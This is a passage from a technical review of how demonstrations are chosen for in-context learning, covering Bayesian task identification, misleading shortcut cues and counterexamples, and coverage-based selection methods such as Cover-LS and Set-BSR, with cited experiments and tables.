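Variety therefore helps only when it separates the rival rules, and only on queries where those rules give different answers. Both rules give the same answer for "Warm, funny and beautifully acted", so a model that cannot tell them apart is no less accurate on that query. Queries that resemble the demonstrations will often be of this kind, whereas shifted queries are more likely to expose a difference between the rules. This is a reason to expect variety to help more under a distribution shift, and it does not come from the theorems of Xiao and colleagues.

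In *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, Tong, Zeng and Zhang point out that "Japan → Tokyo" and "France → Paris" fit both "capital" and "largest city", so a model shown only these pairs cannot tell whether the answer for the USA is Washington or New York. Adding Egypt, Peru and Kenya would spread the examples over four continents without helping, since each country's capital is also its largest city. "Australia → Sydney" and "Turkey → Istanbul" do help, because they fit "largest city" but not "capital". In tests on language models, Tong and colleagues found that examples that identify the task worked better than ambiguous ones.

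Examples on varied topics can help show which task is meant when the candidate tasks make different inputs likely. Suppose one task is judging film reviews, where 97% of inputs concern films and 1% concern each of three other products, including kettles. Another is judging reviews in general, where each of the four products makes up a quarter of inputs. The tasks are equally likely beforehand and fit the labels equally well. After eight film reviews and a query about a kettle, the odds are about 2,000:1 in favour of the film task, even though a kettle query is more likely under the general task. Replacing two of the film reviews with kettle reviews changes the odds to more than 4:1 in favour of the general task. This affects the answer only if the two tasks would label the queried review differently.

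### How quickly the error falls

Tong and colleagues prove a general version of this argument. Let $M(y)$ be the probability that the model gives to an answer $y$, and let $t^*$ be the intended task. Once the number of demonstrations $K$ is large enough,

$$\left| M(y) - p(y \mid q, t^*) \right| \le \beta e^{-\alpha K} + \varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the gap between the real model and an ideal Bayesian predictor, and more demonstrations may not close it. The constant $\beta$ grows with the number of rival tasks and with their prior probability relative to that of the intended task. The rate $\alpha$ depends on how much evidence an average demonstration provides against the rival hardest to distinguish from the intended task.

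Suppose ten demonstrations all separate the mood rule from the "not" rule, but only one of them also separates it from a rule based on the length of the review. If all ten labels fit the mood rule, the odds favour it over the "not" rule by about 3.5 billion to one, but over the length rule by only 9 to 1. Further examples containing "not" would barely improve accuracy. A varied set helps because the prompt writer rarely knows which rival rule is hardest to exclude.

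The bound is of little use for short prompts. In the review example, a separating demonstration adds an average of 1.76 to the natural logarithm of the odds, and the proof sets $\alpha$ to half of this average. With a thousand equally likely tasks, and demonstrations that all separate the intended task from every rival this well, the first term of the bound stays above 1 until the eighth demonstration. Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so the bound is uninformative until then. If only one demonstration in four separates the tasks, the bound is uninformative until the 32nd.

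Tong and colleagues checked the rate in a setting where they could calculate the evidence exactly. The possible tasks were addition, subtraction and multiplication modulo 17, with addition as the true one and 5% of the labels wrong. The ambiguous example was the pair (0, 0), for which all three operations give 0. Repeating it provides no evidence about the task, so an ideal predictor would keep two thirds of its probability on the wrong tasks. The identifying examples came from the 242 pairs for which all three answers differ. When a quarter of the examples were identifying, the ideal predictor's probability on the wrong tasks fell from 50% after one example to 7.5% after eight. When all the examples were identifying, that probability was 4% after one.

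Small transformers trained on the same tasks improved in the same order but far more slowly. After eight examples, their task error was 45% when a quarter of the examples were identifying and 6% when all were. Real models may therefore need many more identifying examples than the odds suggest. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of variety from the effect of identifying examples, because the ambiguous examples all used the same problem and the identifying ones did not. This doesn't matter for the ideal predictor, which would get as much evidence from one identifying problem repeated with independently drawn labels as from many different ones. Exact copies of a demonstration would add no evidence, because a copied label is not a new observation.

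### Variety in wording

Prompts often label each demonstration with an instruction or a field name, such as "sentiment" or "tone". This wording is also evidence about the task. Tong and colleagues call a wording supported if pretraining paired it with the intended task, and unsupported otherwise. Supported paraphrases that vary across demonstrations can add evidence and help the model identify the task faster.

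Unsupported wordings can favour a rival task. If the same wording appears throughout the prompt, it counts as evidence only once, and the demonstrations eventually outweigh it. But if each demonstration has a different unsupported wording, each one adds new evidence for the rival task. Tong and colleagues give the example of support tickets pooled from several companies, each with its own private label for the same task.

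Suppose the odds of the intended task start even, each demonstration multiplies them by 9, and each new unsupported wording divides them by 12. After eight demonstrations with the same wording, the odds are about 3.6 million to one in favour of the intended task. With eight different wordings, they are 10:1 against it, and each further demonstration with a new wording makes them worse. If each new wording divided the odds by only 3, eight different wordings would still leave them at 6,561:1 in favour. Varied wording can therefore reduce or reverse the benefit of varied content, depending on the size of the two effects.

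This result needs an extra assumption. Bayes' rule gives a task zero probability if the prompt contains any wording that has zero probability under that task. Tong and colleagues avoid this by using a transformer's own scores to help extend the likelihoods to such wordings, and they acknowledge that the pretraining data do not determine this extension.

They also tested the idea on Qwen3-235B-A22B, a large open-weight model, with 1 to 50 demonstrations of three-digit addition. In one version, every demonstration used the symbol × but gave the sum as the answer. The model's confidence in the correct digits fluctuated at first and settled as demonstrations accumulated. When the symbol varied among ×, / and −, large fluctuations continued even in long prompts. The result fits the theory, but the test used a single query with a fixed answer. These symbols also have familiar meanings, so they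 probably mislead a model more than a label with no established meaning would.

It is safer to vary the content of the demonstrations and keep their template fixed. Selection rules that compare embeddings of whole texts may not do this, because differences in wording can also raise the diversity score.

### Tasks that pretraining did not include

Demonstrations cannot raise the posterior of a task whose prior is zero. Xie and colleagues assume that the intended task was part of pretraining, and their experiments illustrate why this assumption matters. They trained small models on synthetic text generated from five hidden concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the demonstrations, but the transformer they tested on new concepts failed to learn them from the prompt.

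Tong and colleagues found the same with arithmetic modulo 17. They trained models on $x + 1$, $2x$ and $x - 3$, then asked for the combination $2x - 1$. The error was about 96% with either one or 64 demonstrations. With 64 demonstrations, the error fell below 1% when the models carried out the three familiar steps in turn.

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) show in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* that this limit is not absolute. In their regression experiment, described earlier, models trained on enough weight vectors could also fit new ones. For inputs of eight entries, the threshold was somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 vectors. Below it, further training on the same vectors tied the models more closely to them, while above it, further training brought the predictions closer to ridge regression, which also handles new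 vectors.

Raventós and colleagues conclude that Bayesian inference over the pretraining tasks cannot fully explain in-context learning. Ridge regression is the Bayesian answer for normally distributed weights, though, so these models acted as if their prior were broader than their training data. The reasoning about odds could still hold with such a prior. But if the prior can't be inferred from the training data, the theory becomes harder to test, because many results can be explained by choosing a suitable prior.

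### Departures from Bayes' rule

A Bayesian predictor that treats the demonstrations as independent draws should ignore their order, because a product of likelihoods is the same in any order. But order does affect real models. In the experiments by Xie and colleagues, reordering the same four demonstrations changed accuracy by 10 to 40 points.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a related requirement, the martingale property. If a model adds examples it generated itself to its prompt, its predictions should stay the same on average, because those examples contain no new information. In experiments on synthetic data with Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, this held for short runs of generated examples, but predictions drifted in some longer ones. The models' uncertainty also did not shrink with more data the way it would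 under Bayesian inference. They conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian. Those models are now old, but *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) also reports that language models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update their beliefs in context.

The argument for variety requires only that a model relies less on a rule after seeing a demonstration that contradicts it, not that the model performs exact Bayesian inference. Models may not do even this reliably. In the review example, exact Bayesian inference would still favor the true rule by more than 500,000:1 after seven separating demonstrations with correct labels and one with a wrong label. Yet contradictory demonstrations are known to reduce models' accuracy substantially, and *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) suggests that a model can represent both the correct and the corrupted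 rule and still fail to settle on the correct one.

### How the predictions differ from those of coverage

Judged by coverage, "Japan → Tokyo" is as useful as "Australia → Sydney" for a question about the USA. The Bayesian account predicts that the Australian example is much more useful, because only it distinguishes "name the largest city" from "name the capital".

The two accounts overlap when the task has many unknown parts. If a model has to learn an unfamiliar database language from the prompt, each possible translation of "longest" belongs to a different candidate task. A demonstration containing "longest" both covers the word and rules out other candidate tasks. The first such demonstration completes coverage of the word, but the Bayesian account predicts that another will help if the word's translation is still uncertain. That gain should disappear if the task is already clear, for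 instance from an explicit instruction.

The Bayesian account also predicts that choosing examples carefully matters less in long prompts. If one example in twenty distinguishes between the main candidate tasks, eight randomly chosen examples have a 34% chance of including at least one such example, and 64 have a 96% chance.

However, this theory does not always favour a diversity rule over TopK. For the query "I could not stop laughing", TopK may select "I could not put this book down", whose label would show whether the task depends on mood or on the word "not". A rule that spreads its choices across topics would find that review only by chance.

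## Experiments that plant a misleading cue in the examples

The Bayesian account predicts that an example is most useful when it distinguishes the intended rule from a rival. Researchers can test this by writing demonstrations in which a shortcut and the intended feature both predict every label, then asking the model about cases where the two disagree. The model's answers show which one it followed. If the account is right, adding counterexamples that contradict the shortcut should make the model more likely to follow the intended feature.

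### One prompt, two rules

Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, built prompts of this kind from film and restaurant reviews. This one follows their format, with four invented demonstrations where they used sixteen:

> Input: A tender film with two superb lead performances. Label: 1
>
> Input: The soup was cold and the waiter never came back. Label: 0
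>
> Input: I laughed from the opening scene to the credits. Label: 1
>
> Input: Overpriced noodles in a noisy room. Label: 0
>
> Input: The best dumplings I have eaten in years. Label:

In the demonstrations, every review labelled 1 is positive and about a film, and every review labelled 0 is negative and about a restaurant. The query is a positive review of a restaurant's dumplings, which is out-of-distribution because no demonstration is both positive and about a restaurant. If the model answers 1, it has followed sentiment, and if it answers 0, it has followed topic.

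Si and colleagues paired many such features across four tasks: classifying the sentiment of reviews, detecting toxic comments, natural language inference and answering yes-or-no questions. Each prompt had eight examples per label in random order. For each pair of features, the two rules gave different answers on every query. Each rule's score is the share of the model's answers that match it, so the two scores add up to 100%, and random guessing gives each about 50%. They averaged the scores for each pair over three prompts and 1,200 queries.

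The tests, run in January 2023, used two versions of GPT-3: davinci, the original model, and text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. On reviews, davinci followed mood in 89% of answers and text-davinci-002 in 97%. On natural language inference, davinci followed the intended rule in only 32% of answers and text-davinci-002 in 66%. In its other answers, davinci went by features such as the genre of the text or the words the two sentences shared. An ambiguous prompt therefore does little harm when the model already tends to follow the intended rule.

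### What eight counterexamples changed

Si and colleagues then replaced half of the demonstrations with counterexamples. For example, to teach the models to label reviews by topic instead of mood, they could include positive restaurant reviews labelled 0. The table shows how often the models followed four unusual labelling rules before and after this change.

| Rule to be learned | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
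|---|---|---|
| Film or restaurant | 44% → 100% | 8% → 99% |
| Short or long | 2% → 65% | 1% → 24% |
| Contains a word in capitals | 8% → 57% | 2% → 44% |
| Ends in "!" or "." | 2% → 27% | 1% → 2% |

Eight counterexamples were enough to teach the rule when it was about topic, but they had almost no effect on text-davinci-002 when it was about punctuation. An ideal Bayesian predictor would be nearly certain of the rule in every row. Si and colleagues suspect that models have more trouble recognising features unrelated to meaning.

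Counterexamples can also stop a model from using a shortcut without teaching it the skill it needs. When the shortcut was to use genre instead of the intended inference rule, counterexamples raised davinci's score from 12% to 53%. That is roughly chance, so the model may only have stopped relying on genre.

Telling the model the rule was often as effective as showing it counterexamples. Averaged over all tasks, counterexamples moved text-davinci-002 towards the unusual rules by 21 percentage points, a one-line instruction by 24, and a short explanation after each demonstration by 34. With davinci, which had no training in following instructions, the instruction made things slightly worse.

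This experiment varied whether the examples included counterexamples, but by one measure it did not change how varied they were. For example, a set might contain sixteen reviews, eight of films and eight of restaurants, with eight of the sixteen positive. In the ambiguous set, all the film reviews are positive and all the restaurant reviews are negative. In a set with counterexamples, half of each are positive. In both sets, 64 of the 120 possible pairs differ in topic and 64 differ in mood, so two reviews differ on average in 1.07 of these features. The set with counterexamples contains four combinations of topic and mood instead of two, but a diversity score that counts the two features separately and averages over pairs would be the same for both sets. A selection rule could therefore maximise that score and still return the ambiguous set.

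### Planted words and the size of the model

The shortcuts in these prompts were natural properties of reviews, but Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) planted artificial ones in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*. They added a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut." to every demonstration with one label, and then to queries whose correct answer was the other label. The main tests used four demonstrations and models that were small even for 2023, from GPT-2 to the 13-billion-parameter version of OPT, an open model family.

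On film reviews, the planted trigger sentence lowered the largest OPT model's accuracy from 96% to 62%. This large drop occurred only when the trigger was in both the prompt and the query. Accuracy changed by less than 5 points when the trigger was only in the prompt, and by less than 4 when it was only in the query.

Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models exploit shortcuts more, but their data only partly support this. Among the four OPT models, the largest had the biggest drop in accuracy in six of eight combinations of dataset and trigger, but the smallest drop on product reviews with the planted sentence. In a task of extracting film directors' names, the drop caused by a planted word shrank from 16 points in the smallest OPT model to 7 in the largest. Larger models also started from higher accuracy in most cases, which left more room for it to fall.

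They did not set out to vary diversity, but one of their side experiments bears on it. With eight demonstrations, putting the trigger in just one did more damage than putting it in all four with the target label. The one-trigger prompt was more varied, since only one of the four target-label examples had the trigger. Yet nothing in it contradicted the shortcut, because examples that lack a cue don't show that the cue is unreliable. A counterexample would have paired the trigger with the opposite label.

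The damage generally decreased as the number of demonstrations grew from two to eight, and it was smallest when the trigger appeared at random positions instead of always at the start or end. Choosing the demonstrations that gave the best accuracy on ordinary validation data did not reduce the damage, so tuning a prompt only on queries like its examples may not protect against misleading cues.

### Correct examples that mislead

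A prompt can contain a shortcut even if nobody plants one and every label is right. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest to find tasks on which larger models did worse, which had 99 entries and 11 winners. In one winning task, Hindsight Neglect, the model must decide whether a person was right to take a bet, based on the bet's expected value (the average result weighted by probability).

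Suppose a bet has a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $20. Its expected value is −$88, so taking it was a mistake even if the person won. In the demonstrations, good bets always won and bad bets always lost, so a model could answer correctly by looking only at the outcome. In the query, judging by the outcome gives a different answer from judging by expected value. One demonstration of a good bet that lost would distinguish the two rules, but ten more bets of different sizes, on different games, would not if the good ones still always won and the bad ones always lost. The dataset has 315 items, and human reviewers agreed with the intended answer on all those they checked.

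These three studies are old, and the direction of their trends with model size is a poor guide to current models. McKenzie and colleagues report that performance on several of the winning tasks recovered in the largest versions of PaLM, a Google model family. But newer models still depend on what the demonstrations show. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models of the Qwen3-VL family, which accept images as well as text, 32 demonstrations with shuffled answers on simple visual questions. The largest model, with 235 billion parameters, fell from 81% accuracy without demonstrations to 58%, while the 2-billion-parameter model stayed at about 63%. Shuffled answers are not a shortcut, but the result shows that a bad prompt can mislead a larger recent model more than a smaller one.

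### Training a model to use the exceptions

Harutyunyan and colleagues, in *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations*, tried to train small transformers with 80 million parameters to use counterexamples in a prompt. The main task was to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs, which a separate vision model had converted into vectors. Waterbirds usually appear against water and landbirds against land. In each prompt, 10% of the examples of each class had the opposite background, so a prompt with 512 examples included about 51 counterexamples. They report accuracy for the combination of bird and background, out of four, where it was lowest.

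Ordinary training produced models that ignored the examples in the prompt. They scored about as well with four examples as with 512, because the task never changed and the weights could store it. Shuffling the vector entries differently for each training prompt forced the models to learn from the examples. The training queries also paired each bird with each background equally often, so the shortcut of relying on the background no longer helped.

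This second change made no clear difference on the original photographs, whose vectors contain little information about the background. In a harder version, with a strong background signal added to each vector, balanced queries raised accuracy on the worst combination from 77% to 90% with 512 examples. The test prompts contained the same proportion of counterexamples in both cases, so the gain came from training and not from a better choice of demonstrations.

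The ability did not transfer to a shortcut much stronger than those seen in training. Harutyunyan and colleagues also trained models on many animal-classification tasks with artificial shortcuts of varying content. With 256 examples, the versions trained on shuffled vectors reached 90% or more on the original bird photographs, but less than 3% on the harder version. A conventional classifier fitted to the same number of examples reached 65% on the harder version, so the counterexamples contained enough information for the transformers to do much better.

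### Ambiguous and identifying pools

Tong and colleagues, in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, extended the comparison to recent language models. For each of two tasks, they wrote one pool of ten ambiguous examples and one of ten identifying examples. In one task, the model names the sport associated with a country; in the other, it names a person associated with a company, such as its founder. For sports, the identifying examples paired countries with distinctive national or traditional sports. The test questions were the same for both pools.

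The table gives the accuracy with ambiguous and then identifying examples, averaged over five runs of 100 prompts.

| Task and model | 2 examples | 4 examples | 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports, Qwen3-30B | 12% / 18% | 15% / 41% | 16% / 56% |
| Sports, Qwen3-235B | 27% / 42% | 27% / 54% | 20% / 60% |
| People, Qwen3-30B | 74% / 91% | 78% / 95% | 82% / 99% |
| People, Qwen3-235B | 71% / 94% | 71% / 93% | 65% / 85% |

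On sports, extra ambiguous examples hardly helped, and the larger model did worse with eight than with four. Extra identifying examples helped both models a great deal. The Bayesian account predicts this pattern. The gap between the pools widened with more examples only on sports. On people it stayed between 17 and 23 points, although Tong and colleagues write that the gap generally widens.

The differences are large, but they come from two hand-written lists per task. A prompt with eight examples uses most of a ten-item pool, so the five runs largely repeat the same examples, and their spread does not indicate how another pair of lists would perform. Tong and colleagues also did not match the pools for variety. Distinctive national sports may well differ from each other more than popular ones do, and they may also be closer to the answers the test requires. The experiment shows that the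 content of the examples matters more than their number, but it does not isolate diversity as a cause.

### When the shortcut comes from training

The misleading cue can also come from a model's prior knowledge instead of the prompt. A vision-language model shown a picture of a three-legged peacock often says it has two legs, because peacocks normally do. Wang and colleagues tested whether demonstrations can correct this error. They assembled 650 ordinary images and 510 counterfactual ones, in which an editing model had changed the number of legs, the colour of an animal, the shape of a traffic sign, the direction of an object or the position of one object relative to another. Two people had to agree on the answer for each image.

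The prompts contained up to 32 solved examples from the same task, balanced between answers and, where possible, between ordinary and counterfactual images. Sixteen examples raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL 235B by 27 points on counterfactual images and by 3 on ordinary ones. The 32-billion-parameter version gained 15 points on counterfactual images and lost 2 on ordinary ones. If the examples had only taught the answer format, accuracy should have risen about equally on both kinds of image. Larger models from four other families also improved by 12 to 30 points on the mixed test as a whole.

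To find out how the examples helped, Wang and colleagues looked at which parts of the image the models used. They applied methods that attach approximate words to a model's internal representation of each image patch, and marked the patches that read as the misleading cue, such as "peacock". With sixteen demonstrations, the models paid less attention to these patches and more to those that showed the answer, such as the legs. The researchers then removed the demonstrations and blocked the misleading patches directly. As a control, they blocked the same number of randomly chosen patches. These are the results for Qwen3-VL 32B on ordinary and counterfactual images together:

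| Task | No examples | Random patches blocked | Misleading patches blocked | 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of legs | 32% | 28% | 46% | 54% |
| Colour of animal | 80% | 84% | 95% | 92% |
| Shape of sign | 86% | 79% | 93% | 95% |

Blocking the misleading patches improved leg counting almost two thirds as much as demonstrations did, and improved colour naming more than demonstrations did. So the model could already do much of the task, but the cue interfered. This fits the idea that demonstrations work by weakening a shortcut, although similar gains do not prove that the two interventions work in the same way inside the model.

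Examples helped less when the underlying skill was weak. In pictures of 8 to 16 simple shapes, where knowledge of animals could not interfere, examples raised accuracy for some counts and lowered it for others. As with davinci on natural language inference, evidence against the wrong method was not enough to teach the model the right one.

Because the main prompts contain counterexamples, varied answers and varied images, comparing them with an empty prompt cannot show which of these matters. Wang and colleagues attribute earlier failures of this approach to too few demonstrations and too little variety in the answers, but this comparison does not test that explanation separately from the effect of counterfactual images.

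Their control experiments on counting legs give a better indication. All used sixteen demonstrations and Qwen3-VL 32B, which scored 32% without any.

| Demonstrations | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Counting legs, ordinary and counterfactual animals | 54% |
| Counting plain shapes | 44% |
| Naming the colours of animals | 35% |
| Naming colours, images from several sources | 27% |
| Naming the colours of plain shapes | 20% |

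Pictures of plain shapes produced about half of the full gain, even though they contain no animal with an unusual number of legs and so do not contradict what the model knows about peacocks. They do rule out recall as the method, because no one could know the number of circles in a picture from memory. An example can therefore be useful if the shortcut cannot solve it, even if it is not strictly a counterexample. Variety alone did not help here, as colour examples from several sources left accuracy below its starting point. However, those examples demonstrated the wrong task, so they are a weak test of whether variety helps within the right one.

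### Could a few counterexamples do all the work?

A sceptic could argue that a varied prompt helps only because it happens to include a few examples that contradict the shortcut. If so, a writer could get the same benefit by adding such examples deliberately and keeping the rest of the prompt uniform. Much of the evidence supports this view. GPT-3 switched from relying on mood to relying on topic when the prompt included counterexamples, while the more mixed prompts of Tang and colleagues, which contained none, gave no protection against the shortcut.

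A comparison in an appendix by Harutyunyan and colleagues comes closest to testing the objection. They trained models on prompts with 128 bird photographs, 32 for each combination of bird and background, and compared them with models given 512 photographs in the usual proportions, including about 26 from each of the two rare combinations. Accuracy on the worst combination was 90.4% with the short balanced prompts and 92.0% with the long ones. The short prompts did almost as well with a quarter as many examples, apparently because they contained a similar number of counterexamples.

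The other results contradict that reading. With 128 photographs in the usual proportions, including only about six from each rare combination, models trained by the same basic method scored 89.9%. Five times as many counterexamples therefore changed the score by half a point, less than the variation between training runs. This comparison used the original photographs, in which the background is a weak shortcut, so neither ingredient had much to correct. The harder version would have been more informative. The models' training also differed, and nobody measured how varied the photographs were within each combination.

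The objection is strongest when the writer knows the shortcut and it holds across the whole pool. Adding a counterexample is then easier and more reliable than hoping a diversity rule will find one.

It is weaker when the shortcuts are accidental. Suppose reviews have 100 irrelevant yes-or-no features, such as containing a comma, and each occurs in half of all reviews regardless of label. In eight independently chosen examples, the chance that a given feature matches the labels perfectly, in one direction or the other, is 2 × (1/2)⁸, or 1 in 128, so the prompt contains 0.8 accidental shortcuts on average. If the eight examples are four pairs of near-copies, they behave like four examples. The chance rises to 1 in 8 and the average to 12.5, too many for a writer to notice and contradict. Each additional example that is not a copy rules out about half of the remaining shortcuts by being a counterexample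 to them. Variety therefore helps here by supplying counterexamples to shortcuts that nobody has identified, so the two explanations do not compete. Near-copies also spread credit to irrelevant features in the minimum-norm model, for much the same reason.

Targeted counterexamples can also worsen performance on ordinary inputs. In the colour task, Qwen3-VL 32B improved from 70% to 97% on counterfactual images with sixteen demonstrations, but fell from 92% to 88% on ordinary ones. About half of the demonstrations showed animals in the wrong colour, which may have made the model rely less on a cue that is usually right. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often unusual cases come up.

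None of these studies varied diversity and counterexamples independently. An experiment that did would need uniform and varied prompts, each with and without two counterexamples to a known shortcut. All four kinds of prompt should be equally long and equally similar to the query. In the restaurant example, the uniform prompts could use reviews of one film and one restaurant, and the varied prompts could use reviews of many. If the sceptic is right, a model should score about the same with both kinds of prompt that include counterexamples, on queries that test the known shortcut. Queries that test other, unplanned shortcuts would show whether variety itself adds protection.

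## Experiments with new combinations of familiar parts

Counterexamples help a model choose between rival rules. With other queries the difficulty is that the model must combine things that no example shows together. Levy and colleagues illustrate this with requests to a calendar assistant, which has to translate each one into a program. In simplified notation, the pool might contain these examples:

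| Request | Program |
|---|---|
| Book a meeting with Jake | CreateEvent(attendee("Jake")) |
| Book a meeting with Anna | CreateEvent(attendee("Anna")) |
| Who is Jake's supervisor? | FindManager("Jake") |

The query is "Book a meeting with Jake's supervisor", and the correct program is `CreateEvent(attendee(FindManager("Jake")))`. Every part of this program appears in the pool of examples, but no example puts `FindManager` inside `CreateEvent`. Answering such queries correctly is called compositional generalization.

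Choosing the nearest examples tends to fail here. If "Jake's" counts as "Jake", the first request shares five of the query's six words, the second shares four and the third shares two. A two-shot prompt chosen by shared words therefore has two examples of booking a meeting and none of looking up a supervisor. Replacing the second example with the third would supply the missing part.

To test how models handle new combinations of familiar parts, researchers split a dataset so that the test programs contain structures or combinations that are rare or absent in the pool of in-context examples. Levy and colleagues used three datasets. GeoQuery has 880 questions about US geography, SMCalFlow-CS has requests about calendars and company hierarchies, and COVR-10 is artificial.

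### Covering the structures a query needs

Cover-LS, the main method of Levy and colleagues, chooses examples to cover the query's "local structures", which are connected pieces of the program's tree. The program above is a chain of four nodes (CreateEvent, attendee, FindManager and a name), so it has ten connected pieces. The two meeting examples contain four of them. Replacing the second meeting with the supervisor question raises this to six. The other four all include the new link between "attendee" and FindManager, which the model has to infer.

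The correct program is unknown when the prompt is built, so the method starts from a guess:

1. A smaller model, T5, fine-tuned on the pool, drafts one or more programs for the query. The method lists all the local structures in these drafts, from largest to smallest.
2. For the first structure on the list, it finds the pool examples that contain it and adds the one whose wording is closest to the query.
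3. It crosses off every structure that the new example contains. It also removes from the pool all examples whose programs differ from the new one only in names and numbers.
4. It moves to the next structure that is still uncovered. If the list runs out, it starts again from the top, until the prompt has 24 examples.

Starting with the largest structures keeps the examples close to the query. Levy and colleagues tried two other rules. Cover-Utt follows the same steps with the query's words instead of program structures, so it needs no draft. DPP (determinantal point process) favours sets of relevant examples whose programs differ from each other, without checking which structures the query needs.

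The table shows the accuracy of Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, with 24 demonstrations. The last column is the difference between Cover-LS and TopK.

| Test split | Random | TopK | DPP | Cover-Utt | Cover-LS | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoQuery, same distribution | 53.7 | 86.3 | 87.0 | 89.0 | 88.7 | +2.4 |
| GeoQuery, new program templates | 49.7 | 78.0 | 81.2 | 82.1 | 85.3 | +7.3 |
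| GeoQuery, new mix of combinations | 42.0 | 71.8 | 77.8 | 77.8 | 79.4 | +7.6 |
| GeoQuery, longer programs | 30.7 | 64.3 | 74.3 | 73.7 | 72.7 | +8.4 |
| SMCalFlow-CS, same distribution | 43.0 | 81.7 | 79.3 | 83.3 | 86.0 | +4.3 |
| SMCalFlow-CS, 0 combined examples in pool | 1.3 | 17.0 | 34.7 | 35.3 | 0.3 | −16.7 |
| SMCalFlow-CS, 8 combined examples | 0.3 | 34.0 | 44.0 | 51.0 | 53.3 | +19.3 |
| SMCalFlow-CS, 16 combined examples | 0.7 | 35.7 | 50.0 | 51.3 | 58.3 | +22.6 |
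| SMCalFlow-CS, 32 combined examples | 2.0 | 50.3 | 59.7 | 69.7 | 73.5 | +23.2 |
| COVR-10, new structures | 69.4 | 61.8 | 62.7 | 78.1 | 64.4 | +2.6 |

These figures come from 100 test questions in each of three runs, so differences of two or three points could be due to chance. The larger differences held up when Levy and colleagues ran the full GeoQuery and SMCalFlow-CS test sets once. Cover-LS gained 4 to 26 points on the compositional splits, except where the pool had no combined examples, and about 3 points on the ordinary splits. Queries that only Cover-LS answered correctly were also more likely to contain a structure missing from the pool than queries TopK could answer, as the coverage explanation predicts.

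Cover-LS failed on SMCalFlow-CS with no combined examples because it relied on T5's predicted programs. T5 had never seen a combined request and got every one wrong, so Cover-LS covered structures that the query did not need. When given the correct program, Cover-LS reached 40.7%. Cover-Utt, which does not depend on T5, doubled the accuracy of TopK.

On COVR-10, random selection beat TopK, which Levy and colleagues attribute to the dataset's small vocabulary. They also compared two selection methods that were given the correct programs for this dataset. Choosing examples to cover the program's structures produced 83.2% accuracy, while choosing the examples with the most similar programs produced only 35.4%.

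### Scoring the set as a whole

Cover-LS requires a trained model that can draft programs. Gupta, Gardner and Singh (2023), in *Coverage-based Example Selection for In-Context Learning*, removed this requirement by measuring coverage on the query's text. Their rule, Set-BSR, compares each word of the query with each word of an example, using embeddings that depend on context. Let $c(s, z)$ be the best match that query word $s$ finds in example $z$. The score of a set $Z$ is

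$$\text{setcov}(x, Z) = \sum_{s \in x} \max_{z \in Z} c(s, z)$$

so each word counts once, with the best match it finds anywhere in the set. Here is how this works for the supervisor query, with made-up values for its four main words:

| Query word | A: Book a meeting with Jake | B: Set up a meeting with Jake | C: Who is Jake's supervisor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| book | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| meeting | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
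| Jake | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| supervisor | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Total | 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.3 |

If the examples are ranked separately, A and B come first. Set-BSR also starts with A, but B adds nothing because A already matches every word in the query at least as well as B does. Adding C instead raises the score from 3.2 to 4.0. A request about the weather would add almost nothing, although a diversity score would rate it highly. When no example can raise the score further, the rule starts a new round of coverage.

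Gupta and colleagues tested seven language models, mostly with eight demonstrations. With Codex, Set-BSR beat cosine similarity by an average of 17 points across six semantic parsing datasets. That average mixes compositional splits with ordinary ones and includes the benefit of comparing words instead of whole texts. The table separates these effects.

| How the examples were chosen | Same distribution | Compositional splits |
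|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of whole texts | 65.6% | 41.1% |
| Word matching, each example ranked separately | 71.5% | 50.9% |
| Word matching, scored as a set (Set-BSR) | 74.4% | 66.2% |

The total gain averaged 25 points on compositional splits, and 15 of those points came from scoring the examples as a set. Set scoring added only 3 points on ordinary splits. The total gain ranged from 14.5 points on one kind of GeoQuery split to 49.3 on SMCalFlow-CS with 32 combined examples in the pool. Without that SMCalFlow-CS split, the average compositional gain would be about 20 points.

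The rule also beat CEIL, a trained selector, on these splits. *Compositional Exemplars for In-context Learning* trains CEIL to pick examples that complement each other and reports gains on all the difficult GeoQuery and SMCalFlow splits it tests. In the comparison by Gupta and colleagues, CEIL averaged 54.3% on compositional splits with Codex, but they had trained it with a much smaller language model, which may have lowered its score.

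Stronger models gained more from Set-BSR. On compositional splits, choosing examples with Set-BSR instead of cosine similarity improved Codex by 25 points, but improved GPT-Neo, which has 2.7 billion parameters, by only 6. Examples in the prompt can supply the missing part, but the model still has to combine the parts.

### Is it variety or coverage?

Sets that cover more of the query also tend to be more varied, so higher accuracy could come from either. Levy and colleagues measured both for SMCalFlow-CS with eight combined examples in the pool:

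| Rule | Query's structures covered | Distinct structures in the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 70.0% | 2,139 | 34.0% |
| DPP | 76.1% | 4,212 | 44.0% |
| Cover-LS | 86.8% | 3,647 | 53.3% |

DPP produced the most varied prompts, but Cover-LS covered more of the query's structures and was 9 points more accurate. If variety mattered most, DPP should have been the most accurate. Variety could still explain why DPP was more accurate than TopK, though DPP also covered 6 points more of the query's structures. Random selection, which usually gives a varied set, scored 0.3% on the same split.

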